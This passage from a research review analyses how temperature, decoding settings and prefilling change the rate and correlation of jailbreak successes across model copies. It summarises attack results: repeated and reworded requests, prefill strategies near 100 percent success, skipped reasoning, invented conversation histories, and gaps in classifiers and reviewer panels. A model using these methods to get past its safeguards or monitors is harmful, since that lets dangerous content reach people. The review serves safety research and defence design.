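Requiring all customers to use the same temperature can raise or lower the correlation between copies' harmful outputs, depending on the temperatures customers would otherwise have chosen. If half would have used T = 1 and half a temperature near zero, the average chance of harm would be 0.5 percent for an ordinary prompt and 80 percent for a risky one, and the correlation between two randomly chosen copies would be 0.49. Moving everyone to T = 1 would lower that correlation to 0.22. If customers would instead have been split between T = 1 and T = 2, the same move would raise the correlation from 0.05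 to 0.22 but cut the rate of harmful outputs from 5.6 to 1.6 percent.

Varied temperatures are also a weak form of diversity. In the one-choice model, if one prompt is riskier than another at one temperature, it is never safer than the other at a different temperature, so customers with different settings still share the same weaknesses. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes an analysis of thousands of programs in which using different programming languages helped because programmers made different mistakes in different languages. That kind of diversity is more useful than varying the temperature, which doesn't give a model different weaknesses in the same sense.

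Even using different models may not be enough to make failures independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program written by various combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. It counted 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. If different models writing in different languages share that many faults, running one model at a mixture of temperatures is unlikely to reduce the correlation much. Customers' system prompts probably vary the behaviour of their copies more than temperature would, although this is a guess.

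### From one choice to a whole answer

Lowering the temperature favors the most likely tokens, but this can make a less likely kind of answer more common. Suppose a model starts 45 percent of its answers with "I" and always refuses in those. It starts the other 55 percent with "There", and 60 percent of those are harmful. At a temperature of 1, 33 percent of all answers are harmful. At 0.5, the share rises to 41 percent. Greedy decoding always picks "There" and then the harmful continuation, so every answer is harmful.

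Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature at each token is different from making likely whole answers likelier. Low temperature favours an opening shared by many moderately likely answers over one that leads to a single very likely answer, because the software rescales the probabilities at every token by an amount that depends on the preceding text. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods agree exactly on the last token, which explains the result in the one-choice example. No general rule predicts whether a lower temperature will make harmful outputs rarer in longer answers.

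The high-temperature figures in the table are doubtful for a different reason. At T = 2, every token becomes more random, including those after the model has started to comply, so an answer may become incoherent before it says anything useful to an attacker. The 9.6 percent is therefore better read as the chance that the model starts to comply than as the chance of real harm. Experiments are needed to show how much of the difference remains when only useful answers are counted.

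In theory, copies of a model running at temperature zero give identical responses to the same prompt, so their failures have a correlation of exactly 1. In practice, the responses can differ. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran two open-weight models five times per prompt at temperature zero. One gave the same text all five times on 73 percent of prompts, the other on 18 percent. Larsen suspects the variation comes from tiny rounding differences when the hardware processes many requests together. Copies can make the same decision in different words, so they may still fail together more often than these figures suggest.

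### When copies see different things

If two copies receive different prompts, the covariance between the prompts' harm probabilities replaces the variance in the formula. For unrelated prompts, that covariance is zero at any temperature, so only the rate matters. A hundred copies with independently chosen prompts would have an 80 percent chance of at least one failure at T = 1 and a 63 percent chance near T = 0. Greedy decoding loses most of the advantage it had in the table because at least one of the hundred prompts will probably be risky.

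Real deployments fall between those extremes. Thousands of copies might read the same poisoned web page or use the same popular prompt template. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who shared faulty evidence. Any two of them could approve an action, and the group approved unsafe actions 97.3 percent of the time. Giving the reviewers different model labels barely changed the result, but sending them evidence by separate routes cut the approval rate to 6.7 percent. The simulation included the shared fault by design, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such faults are.

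A second copy used as a reviewer gets a different prompt, since it judges an answer instead of writing one. But when several copies review the same answer, their errors are correlated again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. The models were rating whether answers were correct, and ratings of harm could behave differently, but a panel of identical reviewers seems to add little for the extra computation.

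### Long agent runs

An agent that works for hours makes many decisions, each in a new context. If each step independently carried the average risk, a run of 100 steps would have the same 80 percent chance of at least one failure at T = 1, and 63 percent near T = 0. The steps aren't independent, because an early choice alters everything the model reads later. At T = 1, that should make copies of the agent diverge. Copies using greedy decoding would keep making the same choices only as long as their tools returned the same results.

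Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide some indirect evidence for the drift. They ran models at least 30 times on each task and divided the errors into a consistent part and a part that varied from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the varying part became. On coding tasks, this held even between longer and shorter runs of the same task.

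For the coding tasks, their measure shows fairly directly how likely copies are to fail together. They recorded which software tests each run passed and used squared error, so the consistent share of the error equals the chance that a second run fails a test that the first run failed. When that share falls, copies fail together less often. This is an inference from their method. The failures were also mostly bugs, and an agent that deliberately pursued a harmful goal might be much more consistent.

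### Training that has already sharpened the model

The effect of a temperature of 1 depends on the model. If training doubled every score, sampling at T = 1 would be equivalent to sampling at T = 0.5 before training, and the example would move up a row in the table, to a lower rate and a correlation of 0.68. Karan and Du review evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding good answers, has a similar effect. The trained models concentrate on answers that were already likely under the original model, and their repeated answers become less varied.

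Besides sharpening a model's output distribution, safety training can reduce the share of harmful answers to a prompt from 60 percent to 1 percent. No temperature setting can turn harmful answers from the majority into the minority, so this matters more than any effect of sampling settings. But safety training may also make the remaining failures more consistent across copies of the model. A provider could keep the temperature at 1 through several generations of models while the answers became steadily less random, and a customer would have to send the same prompt many times to notice.

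## Experiments that vary temperature and other sampling settings

In October 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, which argued that changing the decoding settings of open-weight models was enough to break their safety training. Later work on sampling and safety regularly cites it. For example, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that varying settings such as temperature can substantially raise the rate of harmful answers.

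An attack that tries many sampling settings alters the model's output probabilities, but it also gives the model more chances to produce a harmful answer. If the attack counts as successful when any of twenty settings yields a harmful answer, the attacker has had twenty attempts, and some of the success would have come from asking twenty times at a single setting.

### Many settings or many attempts

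Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the success rate of jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. None succeeded on a single try under any of three judging methods, but half succeeded when the unchanged requests were repeated 100 times at a constant temperature of 0.8. The success rate after 100 tries was 80 percent when measured with a classifier associated with the 2023 paper.

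So the success rate can rise from zero to about half without any change of settings. A success rate for the best of many settings therefore needs to be compared with the result of the same number of tries at one setting. The settings may still have had an effect in 2023.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent closed models 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, repeating each one unaltered up to 500 times. At a temperature of 1, the reported ratios imply that this succeeded on about 19 percent of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 percent for GPT-4o. A single try had succeeded on 0.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At a temperature of 0, repeating the text requests hardly helped, as expected from the formulas for greedy decoding.

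Temperature mattered much less once they varied the wording. With up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, they succeeded on 78 percent of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89 percent for GPT-4o, both at a temperature of 1. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced success on the text models by amounts ranging from 0.7 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The random changes to the input mostly replaced the randomness that temperature had provided. A provider that fixed the temperature at 0 would therefore stop people from succeeding by repeating the same request, but not by repeating it with small changes.

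Hughes and colleagues also found that success grew with the number of attempts roughly along a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. From the first 1,000 attempts, they could predict success at up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law and attributes an apparent change in the curve at large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the test sets. The disagreement affects forecasts for attackers with very large budgets but has much less effect on the comparison between temperatures.

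### Average rates barely move

The most harmful answer from many attempts can look alarming even when the average answer stays the same. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated the test three times on 26 open-weight models and found little variation in the share of instructions each model carried out. They also ran the test with greedy decoding on six of the models.

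| Model | Instructions carried out, T = 0.7 | Instructions carried out, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 65% |

With greedy decoding, all four of the more cautious models complied with unsafe requests slightly more often on this test. Chance could explain most of the differences, though Vicuna's five-point increase may be an exception. Xie and colleagues concluded that choosing greedy decoding over sampling had no significant effect on refusals. The highest temperature tested was 0.7, so the results don't show what happens above that.

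A steady average also doesn't show that the model responds consistently to each instruction. If a model had a 35 percent chance of complying with each of the 440 instructions, independently on each run, its average would typically move by only about 2.3 points from one run to the next. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that a full test would cover a range of settings, but said they lacked the resources to run one.

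### Individual prompts do change

Larsen analysed each prompt separately. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and included no jailbreaks. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

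Between 18 and 28 percent of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 answers. The table gives the share that received more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
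| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes are smaller than a switch from refusal to compliance. Averaged over the models, 24.9 percent of requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. That falls to 11.4 percent if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8 percent if it counts as compliance. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adds noise. In 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 produced identical text five times at a temperature of 0, it gave the five copies mixed labels.

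The instability also varied by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that definition, 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability therefore concerned whether to reproduce a book or song, and the models may not have been trained to follow a clear rule about that.

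A higher temperature made the answers less consistent but did not make full compliance more common. The rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0 percent, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some of the answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as help.

Unstable requests are useful to someone seeking a harmful answer because repeating them may get a model to comply. A model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or about 13 percent. Larsen estimates that a user would need two tries to get compliance for the median combination in that group. With only 20 answers to each request, the experiment would miss most failures that happen once in a thousand tries.

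### What agreement between answers shows

In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as judge, Larsen measured how often a single answer's label matched the majority label of the five answers given at the same temperature. They matched 98.7 percent of the time at T = 0, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. All these figures are slightly high because the single answer is one of the five.

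Using five seeds amounts to giving five copies of the model the same prompt, so the figures show that copies behave less alike as the temperature rises. They do not measure the correlation between harmful answers, because most of the agreement is agreement to refuse. About 83 percent of this model's answers were refusals. If every request had carried the same risk, so that copies failed independently, an answer would still have matched the majority of its five about 83 percent of the time. Agreement at T = 1 was 90.3 percent, only about seven points higher. In the rare cases that matter most, where one copy complies, the figures do not show how likely the next is to comply too.

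Researchers could roughly estimate that correlation from data Larsen has already released. The data include five answers to each request at each temperature, which make ten pairs. Counting the pairs in which both answers comply would give an estimate at each of the four temperatures, for four models.

### Temperatures above 1, and rules for discarding tokens

Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models at higher temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. They also discarded improbable tokens to keep the text readable, which partly addresses the concern that a model at temperature 2 is too incoherent to do harm. For each model, they took the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each prompt at every temperature.

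At T = 2, an average of 91.9 percent of the answers to those prompts were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84 percent, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three prompt collections. When each prompt was answered ten times, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57 percent would have lost it at least once. The comparison is rough because the 8.1 percent includes incoherent answers, but it suggests that a minority of prompts account for most of the failures.

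These figures overstate the harm. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. The answers also stopped after 128 tokens, too soon to show how a long piece of reasoning would end.

Higher temperature seems to weaken refusals at the start of the answer. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts in one collection, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43 percent of its answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like a known refusal.

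Howard and colleagues use this to protect refusals without limiting the temperature. Their software first runs the model greedily for a few tokens. If the text begins like a refusal, the software continues greedily and returns that answer. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples from the start at the customer's chosen temperature. This kept 98.3 percent of refusals at T = 2 and added between 2.2 and 4.3 percent to the typical response time for other prompts. A provider worried only about losing refusals at high temperatures could use this method instead of banning those temperatures, but it can't help with harmful requests that the model already accepts under greedy decoding.

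Failures on identical prompts rose steadily with temperature in two other papers, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026). The latter also reports that no temperature eliminated failures. The two papers describe this stage of the experiment in almost the same words, so it's safer to treat them as one piece of evidence. Their trend differs from Larsen's compliance figures, which could be partly due to different models, prompts and definitions of failure.

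The rule for discarding tokens may matter as well. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful answers that Llama 3.1 8B could give under various rules. With top-k set to 5, 10 or 20, the search found a harmful answer to more than 90 percent of requests, notably more than with top-p set to 0.8 or 0.9. This is probably because top-k keeps some unlikely openings even when a refusal has nearly all the probability. However, the search only shows whether a harmful answer is possible, and ordinary sampling might produce it very rarely.

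### Whether copies fail together

Hughes and colleagues come closest to measuring how temperature changes joint failures. They took altered prompts that had already produced one harmful answer and resent each one 100 times. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average of 46.0 percent of the new answers were harmful at T = 1 and 51.7 percent at T = 0. The averages are similar, but at T = 0 the prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. This is the higher correlation between copies that the formula predicts for greedy decoding.

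They don't calculate that correlation. They chose prompts that had each already worked once, so everyday prompts would give different numbers. The split does suggest that the effect of greedy decoding persists in a commercial API, even though answers there still vary somewhat at T = 0.

Other evidence comes from tasks in which models fail by making mistakes rather than by giving harmful answers. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) reports how often several copies of Qwen 2.5 32B misdiagnosed the same medical cases. The correlation between their errors was 0.690 when the copies had the same temperature and the same persona (a role assigned in the instructions). It was 0.677 when only the temperature differed, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.648 when only the persona differed. If harmful answers behave similarly, letting customers choose their own temperatures would do little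 to stop their copies from failing together, and different system prompts would do only slightly more.

In one test, lowering the temperature made copies of a model behave more alike mainly when they read the same text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that use tools and found that the agreement score between repeated runs of Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.911 at T = 0 to 0.762 at T = 0.7. Agreement between runs in different languages barely changed, from 0.664 at T = 0 to 0.655 at T = 1. Translation is a large change to a prompt, however, and two businesses with similar instructions in English might get more similar behaviour.

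The choice of model may matter far more. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents on the same missions and recorded whether each met a set of requirements. When both agents used the same model, one failed 39.4 percent of the missions and the other 37.2 percent. In 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed, both did. These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.9, and the effect persisted when the agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. When the models came from different companies, the odds of one agent failing were still about 18 times higher if the other had failed, even in the arrangement where the link was weakest. Hughes and colleagues found a similar overlap for harmful requests, where those that took many attempts on one model usually took many on others.

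In mathematics, by contrast, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a correlation close to zero between attempts at competition problems by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 1. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many values. Its score also changed little with temperature: 38 at 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1 and 37 at 1.2. The correlation is about 0.7 in diagnosis and about zero in mathematics, so neither result is much of a guide to the correlation between harmful answers.

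None of these experiments reports the correlation between copies' harmful answers at more than one temperature, and a direct measurement is hard to find. The largest gap in the evidence concerns reasoning models and agents. Experiments that varied their temperature counted correct answers or consistent actions, while those that counted refusals used short answers from fairly small models. The argument that a fixed temperature prevents copies from all failing together therefore rests on the formula, the split that Hughes and colleagues saw at T = 0, and analogies with other kinds of failure.

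### Whether a fixed setting makes tests more valid

A fixed temperature might also improve safety indirectly, by ensuring that evaluators test the model at the temperature customers use. Temperatures vary widely between safety tests. Xie and colleagues note that the benchmark TrustLLM used 1 for generated text and that an early benchmark from the industry group MLCommons used 0.01. They used 0.7, except for two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, where they had to use 1 because OpenAI's API didn't let them change the temperature.

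When evaluators and customers use different temperatures, tests can miss failures. A test of Llama 3.1 8B at T = 0 is highly repeatable, but it measures only greedy decoding, and a customer who runs the model at T = 1 will see more variation. On the models that Howard and colleagues tested, a prompt that passed a greedy test could still get a different answer at T = 2. If the provider allows only one temperature, this mismatch can't occur, because evaluators and customers who send the same text sample from the same probabilities.

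They rarely send the same text, however, and the differences can affect results more than temperature does. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety lowered compliance by 8 to 16 points on the five models for which Xie and colleagues tried it. Rewriting the instructions in technical language raised compliance by 8 to 19 points on eight models. Switching to greedy decoding had changed it by at most five points. An unrealistic prompt could therefore make a test less representative of deployment than the wrong temperature would.

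Matching the temperature also doesn't determine how many answers a tester needs. At a fixed temperature, the share of requests that Llama 2 7B answered harmfully rose from zero to about half as more answers were sampled. Fixing the temperature at 1 also makes each test less precise than greedy decoding would. In Larsen's figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at T = 0 matched the majority of five answers 98.7 percent of the time, while the majority of three answers at T = 1 did so 94.8 percent of the time. Outside evaluators who pay for each answer must therefore spend more to get the same precision. They also can't use greedy decoding for comparison, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends as a supplement to tests with ordinary sampling.

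A provider could instead leave the settings open and test at several temperatures, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly if customers can also change top-p and top-k. Testing only the lowest and highest temperatures could miss risks in between, because the risk in a long answer may not rise or fall steadily with temperature. Testing one setting thoroughly takes less work than testing many, which is the strongest argument for a fixed value. That benefit lasts only if the provider keeps the value or repeats the tests when it changes the default.

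## Experiments that write the start of the model's answer

Prefilling can change a model's behaviour far more than switching to greedy decoding did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat. The model carried out almost none of them when asked directly, but it produced harmful content 42 percent of the time when the researchers prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

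"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" explains these results by proposing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest nearly as it was. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Qi and colleagues compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, with and without safety training. The trained versions nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama began 96.1 percent of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

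Then they prefilled refusals into the versions without safety training. With no prefill, that version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma, the same opening lowered it from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Both models had learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore produce most of its visible effect by changing only the opening of an answer.

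To see whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 instructions. They fed these answers to both versions of each model and compared the predictions for the next token at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of a × log(a / b)

Here a and b are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models, respectively, give a token. The sum is zero if the two models agree exactly. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

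The usual training methods make this likely. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model wrote itself, and a model that opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would need to penalise.

In the extreme case, a model would never start a harmful answer but would always finish one that someone else had started. It would appear perfectly safe in ordinary tests, yet every prefill would succeed. Llama 2 is some way from that extreme, since it avoided giving harmful help about 43 percent of the time even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 42.1 percent after five prefilled tokens to 56.1 percent after 20, but only to 57.0 percent after 40.

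### Training a model to recover

If the problem is that models never practise stopping partway, the obvious remedy is to make them practise. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. In half the cases k was zero, which is an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to harmless requests, so that it wouldn't start refusing everything. Training minimised this quantity:

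0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(original answer | harmless request)

The table shows the share of the 330 instructions on which each attack succeeded. The suffix attack adds a string, found by computer search, to the user's request. Huang and colleagues published the decoding attack in 2023.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before the extra training | After |
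|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The decoding attack became much less effective, even with no limit on temperature. The model remained almost as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. However, the prefills in the test closely resembled those used in training. Each was the opening of a plain harmful answer, and none was longer than the 100 tokens used in training, so a more inventive prefill could still work.

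Later work also suggests that safety training can vary in depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. At token positions 20 to 100, the paper's method averaged 9.0 on this measure across three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The paper credits this stronger suppression for its method's better resistance to prefills.

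*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity may indicate that an answer is harmful even while the model keeps writing it. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the internal activity at that point. A linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. A provider could use such a signal to stop a prefilled answer, but someone running the model on their own machine could leave the check out.

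### Fifty open-weight models

The broadest test of models newer than Llama 2 comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They used 23 prefilling strategies, none designed for a particular model, with five variants of each for every request. Most of the prefills came from a copy of Gemma 3 27B modified not to refuse requests. The 179 requests were unambiguously harmful and mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

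Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored from 0 to 5 how much each answer would help someone do harm, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did.

The best single strategy succeeded on 74 percent of requests to GLM-4.7 and on over 90 percent to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Instruct. If an attacker could use all 23 strategies, the success rate was close to 100 percent for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with success rates of about 32 percent for the best strategy and 75 percent for all 23. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

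Averaged over six recent models, prefilling a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6 percent of requests, a phrase that named the topic on 47.1 percent, and the most effective strategy on 73.7 percent. A test that tried only a generic phrase would have made several of the models look much safer than they are. Developers may have trained newer models against the simplest prefills, or the models may have become more resistant for other reasons.

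### Prefilling compared with retrying

Struppek and colleagues tested five variants of each of 23 prefill strategies, which makes 115 attempts at each request. Because repetition alone can raise the success rate, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill as a baseline. To compare the baseline with single strategies, they divided its answers into 23 groups of five and reported the best group. This gave the baseline the same number of attempts and the same chance to benefit from picking the best result afterwards.

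Some models often gave harmful answers without a prefill when the researchers repeated a request. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of requests this way, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its total with all strategies. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also failed often when requests were repeated. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, and most of the increase in their harmful answers with prefilling came from something other than the number of attempts.

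The prefill alone may not explain the difference between the attack and the baseline. The baseline repeated identical text, while the attack used 115 different texts, and Hughes and colleagues had found that varying a request works much better than repeating it. A baseline with 115 rewordings of each request would have been a stricter test. Still, rewording seems unlikely to explain why five variants of one strategy succeeded on more than 90 percent of requests, especially on models that usually refused.

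These attack success rates count a request as a success if any of five tries works, so they are not the share of prefilled answers that are harmful. If all requests were equally risky and the tries were independent, a 37 percent chance per try would give a 90 percent success rate. A developer estimating how much damage one prefill could do needs the per-try rate.

When Struppek and colleagues read answers themselves, they found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions. They didn't check whether the instructions in the answers would work in practice. Most of the requests asked for general information and needed little reasoning, so the results may not carry over to hard technical problems.

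### Prefilling a reasoning model

An attacker who runs a reasoning model locally can write the start of its reasoning or the start of its final answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly wrote the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen models often gave detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks, which makes sense for an open-weight model because its user can read the reasoning. On an API that hides the reasoning, much of this text would not reach the customer.

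By contrast, prefilling the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss succeeded on only 25 percent of requests for the 120B version, even when the researchers used all their strategies, because the model usually identified the request as against its rules and refused. When they left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer, success rose to at least 99 percent. Much of the model's resistance seems to depend on reasoning before it answers. A closed API that lets customers prefill a reasoning model's answer could remove that protection if the prefill also skips the reasoning.

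Skipping the reasoning gives the attacker a less capable model. Almost every strategy lowered the 120B model's score on mathematics problems, by 10 to 54 points from a baseline of 96.2 percent. This loss matters less for harmful requests that mainly call for facts. Attackers can also avoid such a large loss, because a prefill tailored to the model's usual way of reasoning succeeded on 92.2 percent of the harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

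Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its refusals. Abliterated versions of gpt-oss and the two Qwen3-Next models answered between 78 and 98 percent of the requests, roughly the same as prefilling with all strategies. Another model rated the answers from prefilling as more thorough for gpt-oss, and those from abliteration as more thorough for both Qwen models.

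### The public argument over closed APIs

None of these tests covered a closed model with separate safety classifiers in front of it, and the argument about closed APIs has mostly been about those classifiers. It took place on the forum LessWrong, in *evhub's Shortform*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety work, had asked there what the company should do differently. Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested disabling prefilling. He wrote that no model he knew of, including Claude, defended against it perfectly, and that OpenAI disabled it "for safety" even though customers loved the control it gave them.

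Sanders also argued that if every major provider disabled prefilling, none would lose customers to another for doing so. The longer one of them continued to allow it, he argued, the more likely all would be to give up and serve their models in less safe configurations. He said he was open to the objection that prefilling adds little to the harm other jailbreaks can already do.

Someone apparently from Anthropic replied below the comment that one reason "why we allow this" was that Anthropic thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to prefilling. The person wrote that they could "now" give this reason, so Sanders probably wrote before Anthropic announced the classifiers on 3 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, and an updated version did about as well on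 synthetic tests with a 0.38 percent increase in refusals.

The reasoning behind that reply is sound but incomplete. A prefill gets past the point where the model would have refused, but a classifier that reads the answer can still stop it. However, a classifier that reads only the newly generated text could miss harm that depends on what the customer wrote in the prefill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the previous generation of classifiers was vulnerable because it examined outputs in isolation. The later system it describes reads each answer together with the conversation. Classifiers also help only on the subjects their developers train them to catch, so one trained to catch content about weapons might miss a prefilled request about fraud.

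Another commenter, who disagreed with Sanders for a different reason, thought that banning prefills added too little robustness to justify its drawbacks. They thought AI companies should work on jailbreaks mainly as practice for more dangerous future models, and that this ban would be poor practice. They expected measures like it to reduce direct harm now but increase risk in the long term. They didn't explain this in detail, but their premise was that companies weren't planning to behave cautiously once existential risks were high, and that work on smaller present harms would take resources away from reducing those risks. Measuring jailbreaks can't settle this disagreement, because it is about priorities.

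Anthropic's release notes don't show whether this exchange influenced its decision to stop accepting prefills in 2026.

### Imitating a prefill

Sanders later clarified that he meant an unfinished answer that the model must continue. He added that OpenAI did let customers make up complete earlier answers and present them as the model's own. A provider whose API accepts conversation histories from customers has trouble preventing this, because it may not know which answers the model wrote.

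Invented conversation histories can get a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. Abhinav Pola gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a hundred invented exchanges, followed by questions from a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. The model declined only 1.5 percent of the questions when the exchanges used the API's own labels for user and assistant, but declined all of them when the same kind of history appeared as ordinary text with the labels typed in. Pola took this as a reason to end prefilling, and objected that Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge seemed to allow only one prefilled turn when real attackers use hundreds. But a ban on unfinished answers still allows complete invented turns, so Pola's result is better evidence for checking conversation histories than for the ban Anthropic adopted.

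It also suggests that imitation in plain text can fail badly, at least on one model in an informal test. But Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models can't reliably distinguish text in their own labelled sections from text a user supplied (summarised in Willison, 2026).

A customer can also ask the model to begin its answer with certain words. ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* describes a small library that does this for developers whose programs broke when Anthropic removed prefilling. The library intercepts the prefill before it reaches the API and turns it into an instruction in the system prompt. This usually works for an opening curly bracket, but the model can refuse to write a harmful opening because it still has to produce the first token itself.

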